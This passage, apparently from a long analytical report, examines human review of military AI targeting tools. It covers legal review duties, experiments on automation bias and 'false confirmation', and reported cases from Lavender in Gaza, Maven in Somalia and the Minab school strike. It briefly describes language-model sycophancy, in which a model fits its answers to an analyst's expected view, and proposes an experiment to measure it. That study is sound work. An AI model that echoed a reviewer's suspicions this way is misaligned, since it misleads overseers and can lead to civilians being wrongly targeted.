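Even on Buchan's reading, Article 36 would leave large gaps. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy, limits them to weapons and weapon systems, and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel recommends reviews but does not call them a customary duty. According to a 2019 count that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, and states tend to keep the results secret.

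The rule also sets a different test from Article 57. A reviewer under Article 36 decides whether the law would prohibit using the tool, perhaps with conditions attached. A tool could pass even if an easy change to its features, which Wolf would require, would spare many civilians. Buchan thinks that a state must repeat the review after a material change. It is unclear whether moving a cut-off would count, although in the example above, moving from the original cut-off to the loose one triples the number of civilians flagged without any change to the software.

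Companies have few duties of their own. Sari and Evans find that Article 36 does not apply when a business develops a tool independently of government, and that no international rule requires companies to design only tools that forces can use lawfully. Britain can punish company staff who help commit certain war crimes, and it can refuse an export licence, but both measures concern how someone will use the product. A state is responsible for what a company does on its instructions or under its control.

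In practice, the buyer has to turn the law into requirements that a company can meet. Sari and Evans criticise the British Ministry of Defence for not doing this. Its main directive on AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and tells companies to obtain their own legal advice. They warn that if legal problems emerge only after years of investment, calls to interpret the rules loosely will grow. The organisation would then want the tool approved as well as the targets.

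### When the reviewer mostly agrees

If a reviewer approves every nomination, the review corrects none of the tool's mistakes, and 35 per cent of the approved targets are civilians with the original cut-off. A reviewer who never rejects a fighter reduces that share to 33 per cent by catching one in ten of the wrongly flagged civilians, to 21 per cent by catching half, and to 5 per cent by catching nine in ten. The very strict cut-off reduces it to 8 per cent even if the reviewer approves everything. It misses 6,000 more fighters than the original, but the reduction does not depend on anyone resisting pressure to approve.

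A force's opinion of its reviewers also affects how it applies Wolf's test to the tool. The strict cut-off takes 5,880 civilians off the original list. If the force believes its reviewers would have caught nine in ten of them, it will calculate that the change spares only 588 people. If the reviewers really catch one in ten, the change spares 5,292. A force that overrates its reviewers could therefore decide in good faith that a better design is not worthwhile, even though the law requires it under Wolf's test.

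Wolf's framework is harder to apply to language models, which have no fixed features or cut-off that a force can examine before use. The force could not establish one error rate for such a tool from the software alone. It would have to test the model with the questions its analysts ask, including those that reveal what answer the analyst expects.

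## Whether human reviewers catch the tool's errors: the experiments

A military force that believes its reviewers catch nine in ten of a tool's errors has little reason to buy a better tool. Experiments only partly support that belief. Most of them measure how people respond when a tool's output conflicts with their own judgment, but confirmation pressure arises when the output matches it.

### West Point cadets and members of the public

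In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, using a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. The time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. After the cadet answered, a supposed teammate offered an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers presented this teammate as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds no advice arrived, and the cadet could not reconsider.

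The comparison group was 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could check it against the guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent and the public in 45.1 per cent.

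The figures for wrong advice look low partly because their denominator is all the trials, including those in which the advice was right. About half of the advice was wrong, so the rate of mistakes when it was wrong was about 8 per cent for cadets (20 mistakes in half of 516 trials) and about 18 per cent for the public (143 in half of 1,592). Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the trials with wrong advice alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The results were nearly the same, at 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public.

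Even these error rates may be too low, because the totals seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues describe the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted that answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, would produce about 520 trials with advice of either kind, almost exactly the number analysed. The same calculation also matches the total for the public. A participant who has already given the same wrong answer as the AI cannot switch to it, so including such trials lowers the error rate. Including trials in which both were right probably also raises the rate of rejecting right advice, because participants who had no reason to change their answer would count as rejecting it. The 44 to 45 per cent rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

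Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing when there are only two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference in how the groups responded to advice remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common, and all attended one academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

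Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the researchers set the adviser's accuracy at random, so it had no connection with the description.

### When the tool shares the reviewer's mistake

Kahn and colleagues count an error as automation bias only when a participant switches to a wrong answer. If a cadet mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy one, the AI makes the same mistake, and she keeps her answer, they don't count the error.

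| First answer | AI's advice | Do they agree? | What a count of switches can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Nothing of interest, since no error exists |
| Right | Wrong | No | How often people adopt the AI's error |
| Wrong | Right | No | How often people accept a correction |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Nothing, although the error survives |

*Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), a thesis on doctors who work with AI, calls the combination in the last row "false confirmation". This is the combination that confirmation pressure produces. In the earlier example of 100 nominations, the staff had misjudged 30 civilians, and a tool that echoed half the time confirmed 16.5 of them. A reviewer's ability to resist a tool that contradicts her does not protect those civilians, because the tool agrees with her about them.

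Counting the errors people keep after receiving advice that agrees with them would not show the effect of that agreement either. The cadet might have kept her mistake even if she had received no advice. Researchers also need to know how often people correct themselves when they look again on their own. Kahn and colleagues' experiment does not provide this comparison, because participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice.

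### The missing experiment

An experiment could measure the effect directly. Researchers would give intelligence analysts files on people whose true status is known, including civilians with suspicious-looking records. Each analyst would judge every file alone and state how confident they were. The researchers would then randomly assign each file in which an analyst had wrongly nominated a civilian to one of three treatments. In the first, the analyst would review the file again without a tool. In the second, the analyst would see an answer from a tool that agreed with the nomination. In the third, the analyst would see an answer from a tool that had assessed the file without access to the analyst's view.

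Suppose that analysts correct 30 of every 100 mistakes when they review a file alone, but only 10 when a tool agrees with them, so the agreement prevents 20 corrections. The group with the independent tool would show how many more mistakes a real second opinion could catch. With a language model, researchers could create both tool treatments by asking the same model about the same file, once with the analyst's opinion in the question and once without.

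The trial need not be large. By the usual statistical conventions, about 62 misjudged files in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 10 per cent, if each file came from a different analyst. Researchers should also record whether analysts open the underlying phone records or photographs, because a tool that agrees with them could lead them to stop looking for evidence, and their final answers alone would not reveal that.

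Nobody appears to have published such a trial with military staff. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle experiment is similar in one respect, since it compared a random source with a chatbot that supplied confirming examples. But its participants were members of the public, not professionals, and they had no files to reopen.

### Earlier experiments with AI advice

The West Point study took its data on members of the public from a larger experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. If this pattern holds, short training courses might move staff from distrust to overconfidence.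 But very few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. In the later comparison between cadets and young members of the public, background in AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice.

Errors can be harder to catch when a tool is usually accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is likely because people monitor reliable systems poorly and become less vigilant when errors are rare, as a brief from the American health research agency AHRQ describes.

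Better accuracy can therefore bring a smaller gain than a force expects. In an invented example, a tool makes ten mistakes in 100 nominations and reviewers catch six, leaving four. An improved version makes only five mistakes in 100, but reviewers relax and catch one, so four still remain. In practice the improvement might easily outweigh the loss of vigilance, but a force that measures only the software cannot tell whether it does.

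*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated drone strikes with 135 students, then with 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot, either in the room or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Before the task, the robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers had shown participants images of children and of the devastation from a drone strike.

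When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online group did so in 67.3 per cent. The students' accuracy in those cases fell from about 72 to 54 per cent, and the online group's from 65 to 41 per cent.

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer in 98.8 and 97.8 per cent of cases, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The agreement was random, so it should not have made anyone more confident, and it made participants surer of wrong answers as well as right ones. Given the participants' initial accuracy, roughly 28 per cent of the students' answers that the robot agreed with were wrong, as were roughly 35 per cent of the online group's.

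This is the closest existing evidence to the missing experiment, and it supports the idea that empty agreement can remove doubt. It does not show that the agreement stopped anyone from correcting a mistake. No group reconsidered its answers without advice, and the original pictures were gone, so reconsidering would have offered little new evidence. Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures.

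Participants in the drone simulation reversed themselves far more often than Kahn and colleagues' cadets, probably in part because they could not check the robot's advice. They had only their memory to rely on, whereas the identifying features were still visible in the easier aircraft rounds. Those who reversed themselves had started with a confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who did not. If people reviewing targets also defer more when they cannot check the advice, the cadets' results may be a fair guide to how they respond to a classifier that labels a launcher in a photograph. The results would be a poor guide to how they respond to a language model's summary of a man's associates, which is harder to check.

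Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of allies than of enemies. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that people may resist advice to kill more than advice to hold fire. But that resistance protects only people the reviewer has already judged to be civilians.

### Military personnel who distrust the tool

The largest experiment on serving personnel found no sign of automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a real targeting tool. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion in two experiments, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants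 were more willing to approve strikes based on intelligence from human officers than on intelligence from the tool. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

This study seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. Shereshevsky points out that lawyers and ethicists have often repeated that assumption without evidence, but he also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

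Willingness to approve strikes is different from the ability to spot mistakes, however. Personnel might trust software less than a human officer and still approve most of its wrong nominations. Extra detail improves verification if it helps people approve sound recommendations and reject unsound ones. But it could also make every recommendation look better, for example if a tool listed only the incriminating calls in a man's phone records, and so replace aversion with reliance.

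Another military study, an October 2023 survey at two American war colleges, asked officers to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems on a five-point scale. The survey, which its author describes for the Modern War Institute, also cannot show which errors officers would miss, because it measures only what they say about trust.

Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra came closer to observing decisions. In their 2024 experiments, described by the Australian Army Research Centre, participants in simulated battles chose whether to shoot, with or without AI labels on the screen. The findings suggest that people may sometimes ignore the tool's information entirely. If so, even a tool that correctly marks someone as a civilian may not protect that person. A force needs to know how often reviewers ignore correct warnings and how often they accept false confirmations, because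 a low rate of one does not guarantee a low rate of the other.

### Doctors whose mistakes the AI confirms

Medical researchers have studied agreement between professionals and AI more closely. Rosenbacke asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with an AI that also explained its reasons. They made 330 diagnoses. The AI slightly improved their overall performance, but false confirmation accounted for more than two thirds of the errors. In interviews, the physicians seemed to trust the AI blindly when it agreed with them.

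The two-thirds figure shows how many errors a force might miss if it re-examined only the files on which analyst and tool disagreed. It does not establish that agreement caused the errors. If physicians and software find the same cases difficult, they will often be wrong together even if the software influences no one.

Some medical ethicists have proposed a rule of that kind. *AI and XAI second opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a debate in which Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI's second opinion unless it differed significantly from the physician's, while Jongsma and Sand would ask for a second human opinion whether or not the AI agreed. A headquarters would be applying Kempt and Nagel's rule if it called in another analyst only when its software disagreed. Under that rule, the half-echoing tool in the example of 100 nominations would send 17 files for another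 review and let 16.5 civilians through without one.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much an expert is influenced by a mistake shared with an AI. They asked 28 pathology specialists, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The specialists did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI. The analysis focused on cases where their final estimate was wrong.

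When the AI's figure was close to the expert's earlier, mistaken figure, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate and the expert's earlier figure had a weight of 0.25. When the two figures were far apart, the AI's weight fell to 0.43 and the expert's rose to 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the two figures were close (3.87 on a five-point scale) than when they were not (3.24).

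These results fit the idea that people give more credit to advisers who share their view. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because when two numbers are similar, it is hard to tell which one a final estimate follows. The images on which the expert and the AI agreed may also have looked clearer, which would raise confidence even without the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. They expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but it weakened the link between the AI's agreement with the experts and their reliance on it. Overall reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means adopting its figure completely. The researchers suggest that hurried experts may follow the AI whether or not it matches their own view. In target review, following a wrong nomination out of haste would be as dangerous as following it because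 it matched the reviewer's own view. A countdown is also a crude substitute for working conditions, because the pressure in pathology, as in a busy targeting cell, comes mostly from the number of cases.

Language models can mislead trained professionals too. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on how such models work and go wrong. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions for six diagnostic cases. For one group, researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group averaged 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group whose suggestions contained no errors. The training did not fully protect the physicians, and the trial cannot show how much it helped because all of them had taken it. Because the errors were planted in advance, the trial also did not test sycophancy, in which a model fits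 its mistakes to each physician's opinion.

Professional expertise seems to help in some settings and not in others. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. The tool's wrong answers had much less influence on people with more clinical training, but still had some. Rosenbacke and two colleagues reanalysed 4,512 skin-cancer diagnoses by 109 clinicians and found that new mistakes caused by wrong AI advice cancelled most of the benefit of right advice. This problem was worse among the most experienced clinicians.

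Professionals may also keep trusting a tool despite contrary evidence. Vinas, Blanco and Matute's *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports two experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's classifications of patients. In one experiment, the treatment had no effect, according to Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026). A targeting analyst may have even less chance to learn, because a military force does not always find out who died in a strike.

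### How far the results apply to operators

Students and volunteers in short tests are an imperfect substitute for intelligence staff. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course. Fewer than half of those the researchers contacted completed it. Real operators might catch errors that a cadet with ten seconds would miss, because they know their subject better, can consult colleagues and may have days to examine a file.

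Other differences probably make the laboratory figures too favourable. In the aircraft task, about half of the advice was wrong. A tool in daily use may be right far more often, and research on reliable aids suggests that operators would then check it less. Participants also faced no commander who wanted more targets. Kahn and colleagues recognise that senior officers could mistakenly write a standing procedure that requires staff to trust an algorithm more than they should. They propose studying this in experiments with teams.

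The cadets' 20 mistakes also combine errors with very different consequences. In some, the cadet wrongly accepted that an aircraft was friendly, and in others that it was hostile. Both errors can get people killed in war, but only wrongly accepting that an aircraft is hostile is the kind of false positive the duty to verify exists to prevent. With so few mistakes, separate rates for the two errors would be very uncertain.

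Most important, participants in the aircraft, drone and pathology experiments formed their own judgement before they saw the AI's, like the analyst who suspects a phone repairman and then asks a language model about him. An officer who opens a man's file because software has nominated him as a target has no earlier judgement to defend, and the nomination influences how she reads everything in the file. The cadets' low rate of switching is therefore a poor guide to how often she would reject the nomination.

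## What is known from Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Israeli intelligence officers have described the situation that the experiments did not test, in which a reviewer opens a man's file only because software has already flagged him. The other public evidence on AI tools and mistaken strikes is mainly counts of civilian deaths in Somalia and press reports about an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published records of its software's recommendations and reviewers' responses, so most of what is known comes from anonymous officials, journalists and monitoring groups.

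### Lavender and the check that a target was male

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets.

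About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people on Lavender's lists by hand and judged that about 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, confirming only that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks, so a woman on the list meant the system had made a mistake. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

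This check could catch some errors, such as a militant's phone that his wife now carried, but not most of the errors the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a name and nickname with a fighter. A reviewer could correctly confirm the sex of all these people and still approve them as targets. If one in ten of the 37,000 names was wrong, the list contained 3,700 mistakes, though the army did not necessarily approve or attack everyone on it.

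The one-in-ten figure may be too low. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted such people as correctly identified. The figure also applies only to the cut-off in use at the time. One officer said that the number of names depended on where the army set the cut-off, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. He also said that superiors kept demanding more targets, which gave staff a reason to lower the cut-off.

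The Israeli military rejected Abraham's account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the Lavender database is not a list of people it may attack. The two accounts conflict on whether Lavender makes predictions. Both could be partly right about the quality of the review, because the military described its rules while the officers described what they did.

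Later reporting disputes that reviewers needed only a few seconds and a male voice to approve a target. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Israeli rules had required two pieces of human-derived information to support a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without any such support. The 20-second check may therefore have been only the last step of a longer process, or the practice of some units, and six officers' accounts are not enough to establish how common it was.

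The length of the list does not explain why the checks were so short. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts on 12-hour shifts could finish in a little over five days. Ten minutes may still be too little to decide whether someone is a lawful target, and those analysts had other work. But if the testimony is accurate, the army chose to save work that its analysts could probably have done.

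If the officers are right, Gaza is the clearest reported case of a review in which reviewers could hardly reject a target, and the pressure to confirm came from the procedure, not from sycophancy. Once the sample had persuaded the army that the tool was usually right, the army stopped asking reviewers whether the person belonged to an armed group, which the duty to verify required them to determine.

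### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven's arrival

The American military began using Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, compared civilian harm in the two years before that date with harm in the two years after. Airwars compiles its records of American strikes from official statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media and military documents that journalists have obtained (The Intercept, 2020).

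The deaths per strike in this table are calculated from the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

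The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weaker. "About 1 in 7" of 64 strikes is around 9, and "more than 1 in 5" of 153 is at least 31. With so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two proportions about a quarter of the time. The count of deaths is also sensitive to a few very deadly strikes. Because Airwars counts what people report, closer attention from journalists after 2017 could have raised the later figures without any change in the strikes.

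Even if there was an increase, Maven may not have caused it. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required American forces there to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Each of these changes could have led to more strikes, more civilian deaths per strike, or both.

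The causes are harder to separate because the administration loosened the rules in March 2017, so the last nine months of the "before" period already fall under the new policy. A month-by-month count could help. If the harm began to rise in the spring of 2017, the rule change would be the likelier cause, while a jump after December would point towards Maven or something else that arrived with it. Comparing strikes that used Maven with those that didn't would be much better, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Bot Mutiny reports that, for this reason, The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from a large enough sample.

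*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This finding is a fair answer to people who say the tool protects civilians, since they have offered no figures from Somalia. Asked about the findings, Palantir said that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but it gave no figures either. The lack of evidence for a benefit is still consistent with Maven having made no difference.

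More than half of the early Maven software's detections in Somalia were reportedly wrong. Manson writes that the first models correctly detected objects less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Nobody has published how often reviewers there rejected Maven's detections, so it is unclear from the death counts whether reviewers caught its mistakes or accepted them.

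A little more is known about what happened after a detection in Syria. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

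If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and drew attention to it, but somebody misjudged within minutes whether the people inside were fighters. Measuring how often a classifier finds vehicles would miss this kind of mistake. It would also be wrong to say the tool confirmed the commander's suspicions, because no public account covers what he already suspected or what else he saw.

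### How a school stayed on the American target list

The strike on Minab is the best documented of the three cases, largely because several officials have talked to reporters. The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Particle News, citing CNN, reports that it had been a school since at least 2016. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, writes that by 2017 the school appears to have had separate entrances and walls that cut it off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

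An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder reports that other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. It still listed the site as a military facility in 2026. Staff could also have corrected it from public sources. Reuters found the school in a search of Iranian business listings, which Albergotti also mentions.

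Old imagery may not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the playground had already been visible from space for at least a year. If both reports are right, the force had images that could have exposed the error, but either nobody studied them for signs of a school or nobody connected what they showed with the database entry. Newer images would have helped only if someone had checked them for signs of a school.

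In late February 2026 American commanders received an order for an extensive assault on Iran. Erfan writes that the pace of the first day left staff much less time to complete their checks than in earlier wars, and they used Maven to cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting, the optional check on the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official said skipping that step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site. By then the Pentagon had cut its civilian harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people.

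On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. Most accounts say that more than 150 people died, at least 120 of them children. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children killed. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in total, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (July 2026).

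Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, but President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. By 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States at fault. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with two sources and attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The military has still not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, The Yeshiva World reports.

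### Four explanations of the strike

Between March and September 2026 reporters gave four main explanations of the strike, each from unnamed sources.

| Report | Main failure | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March (Albergotti) | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | None in the error itself; AI might have prevented it |
| Bloomberg, June | An analyst's note sat in a tool with no link to the target database | Some experts propose AI as a remedy |
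| CNN, July (Cohen) | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date | None mentioned |
| Bloomberg, September (relayed by Erfan) | Old intelligence, staff cuts and haste combined | Staff relied too heavily on Maven |

Albergotti based the earliest explanation on accounts from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They thought the compound was a "deliberate" target, one that staff had selected in advance and placed on a list Central Command had built over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless they compared old and new images, they would have had little reason to doubt that it was military.

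Bloomberg's June report showed that someone in the intelligence system had already found the mistake. *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), a summary for Russian state media dated 27 June, credits Bloomberg with discovering the unlinked note. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times with the same findings but also mentions the Defense Intelligence Agency's answer to Bloomberg, so the two reports probably share their sources and should count as one. The automated replacement for the old target database is years late, and congressional auditors criticised the system's long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

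CNN's July report suggests that reviewers had reason for doubt. Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), an account of the same events in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, adds that the Pentagon and Central Command declined to comment because the investigation was still open.

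The analyst wrote that the building had become a school, while a warning about a record's age means only that the building may have changed. If the databases carried that warning on hundreds of Iranian sites, commanders could not have known from it alone which entry was wrong. They could have known that the entries needed to be checked again, but they reportedly decided to go ahead without rechecking them.

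Bloomberg's September investigation drew on officials involved in a Pentagon review, who cited outdated intelligence and satellite imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. A report in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), gives nearly the same list, but it and Erfan's partisan newsletter both summarize Bloomberg's work and cannot corroborate it. The Pentagon has not published the review, so outsiders cannot see how much weight the investigators gave each cause.

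These explanations are mostly compatible. Analysts failed to correct the database, the analyst who noticed the change used a tool that was not linked to the database, commanders ignored warnings about old data, and staff expected software to catch errors they had no time to check for. The explanations differ on which failure deserves the most blame. Crootof mainly blames the Pentagon's decision-making, while Woodcock and Dorsey emphasise the loss of friction. Albergotti's claim that AI was wrongly blamed was reasonable in March, but the September report makes it hard to defend in full.

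### What overreliance on Maven meant

The most concrete detail about overreliance is that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't. They seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the site.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If so, the staff were relying on a check that Maven did not perform, much as the crew of the Vincennes had relied on Aegis. Even if Palantir is right that Maven did not malfunction, the people who installed, bought or taught the system may have left its users with a false idea of what it did. There is no public information about what the users' training covered.

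The function that Palantir added to Maven after the strike searches for "factors that would disqualify a target" and for inaccuracies that human reviewers had missed. The Yeshiva World reports that the military also added more open-source intelligence to its process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. The changes suggest that both organisations thought the earlier process involved too little searching for evidence against a target, but they do not establish that the new function would have flagged the school.

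Reports conflict on whether Maven itself proposed the site. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven recommended the school as a target. Pentagon officials say Maven does not independently select or remove targets. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had been on a human-made list for years. All three statements could be true if Maven took an existing entry from the database and presented it to staff as a recommended target.

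If Maven drew the label from the official database, its recommendation would add no evidence to the entry. A reviewer who saw a military facility in the database and a Maven recommendation for the same site would appear to have two systems in agreement, but checking one against the other would only reinforce any error in the record. The analyst's note was the only evidence known to contradict the label, and it had not reached the database or the commanders. The apparent agreement would create confirmation pressure even if the operator had no prior suspicion. The public reports do not show that a reviewer reasoned this way.

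The firmest conclusion is that a record that had been wrong for about ten years went through the targeting process without anyone pointing out that the building was a school. The warnings about old data gave commanders a reason to check what the building was, but did not identify it as a school. It is unknown whether the commanders would have discovered this without Maven. The false entry predates the campaign's AI tools, and a staff without them might also have struck the building, perhaps later. But that staff might have struck fewer targets and spent longer on each.

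David Petraeus, the retired American general, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this does not explain how the human reached that decision.

### The review that nobody ordered

The pressure to confirm may have continued after the missiles landed. American forces normally assess a strike in three stages. The first two establish, among other things, whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target, and staff completed them within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered this third stage as of early July, and that leaving it out was unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

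One of them said that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of the previous year, when the agency's third-stage assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. That assessment angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. Staff who saw this had reason to think that an unwelcome finding could harm the career of whoever produced it.

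An American official gave Cohen a different explanation. He said the Pentagon intended its separate investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command, to replace the third stage because the case clearly needed a thorough and independent inquiry. The investigator submitted findings in April. The official said Central Command then kept them because the failures went back years and needed more examination. Another of Cohen's sources rejected this reasoning and said both reviews could have run at the same time.

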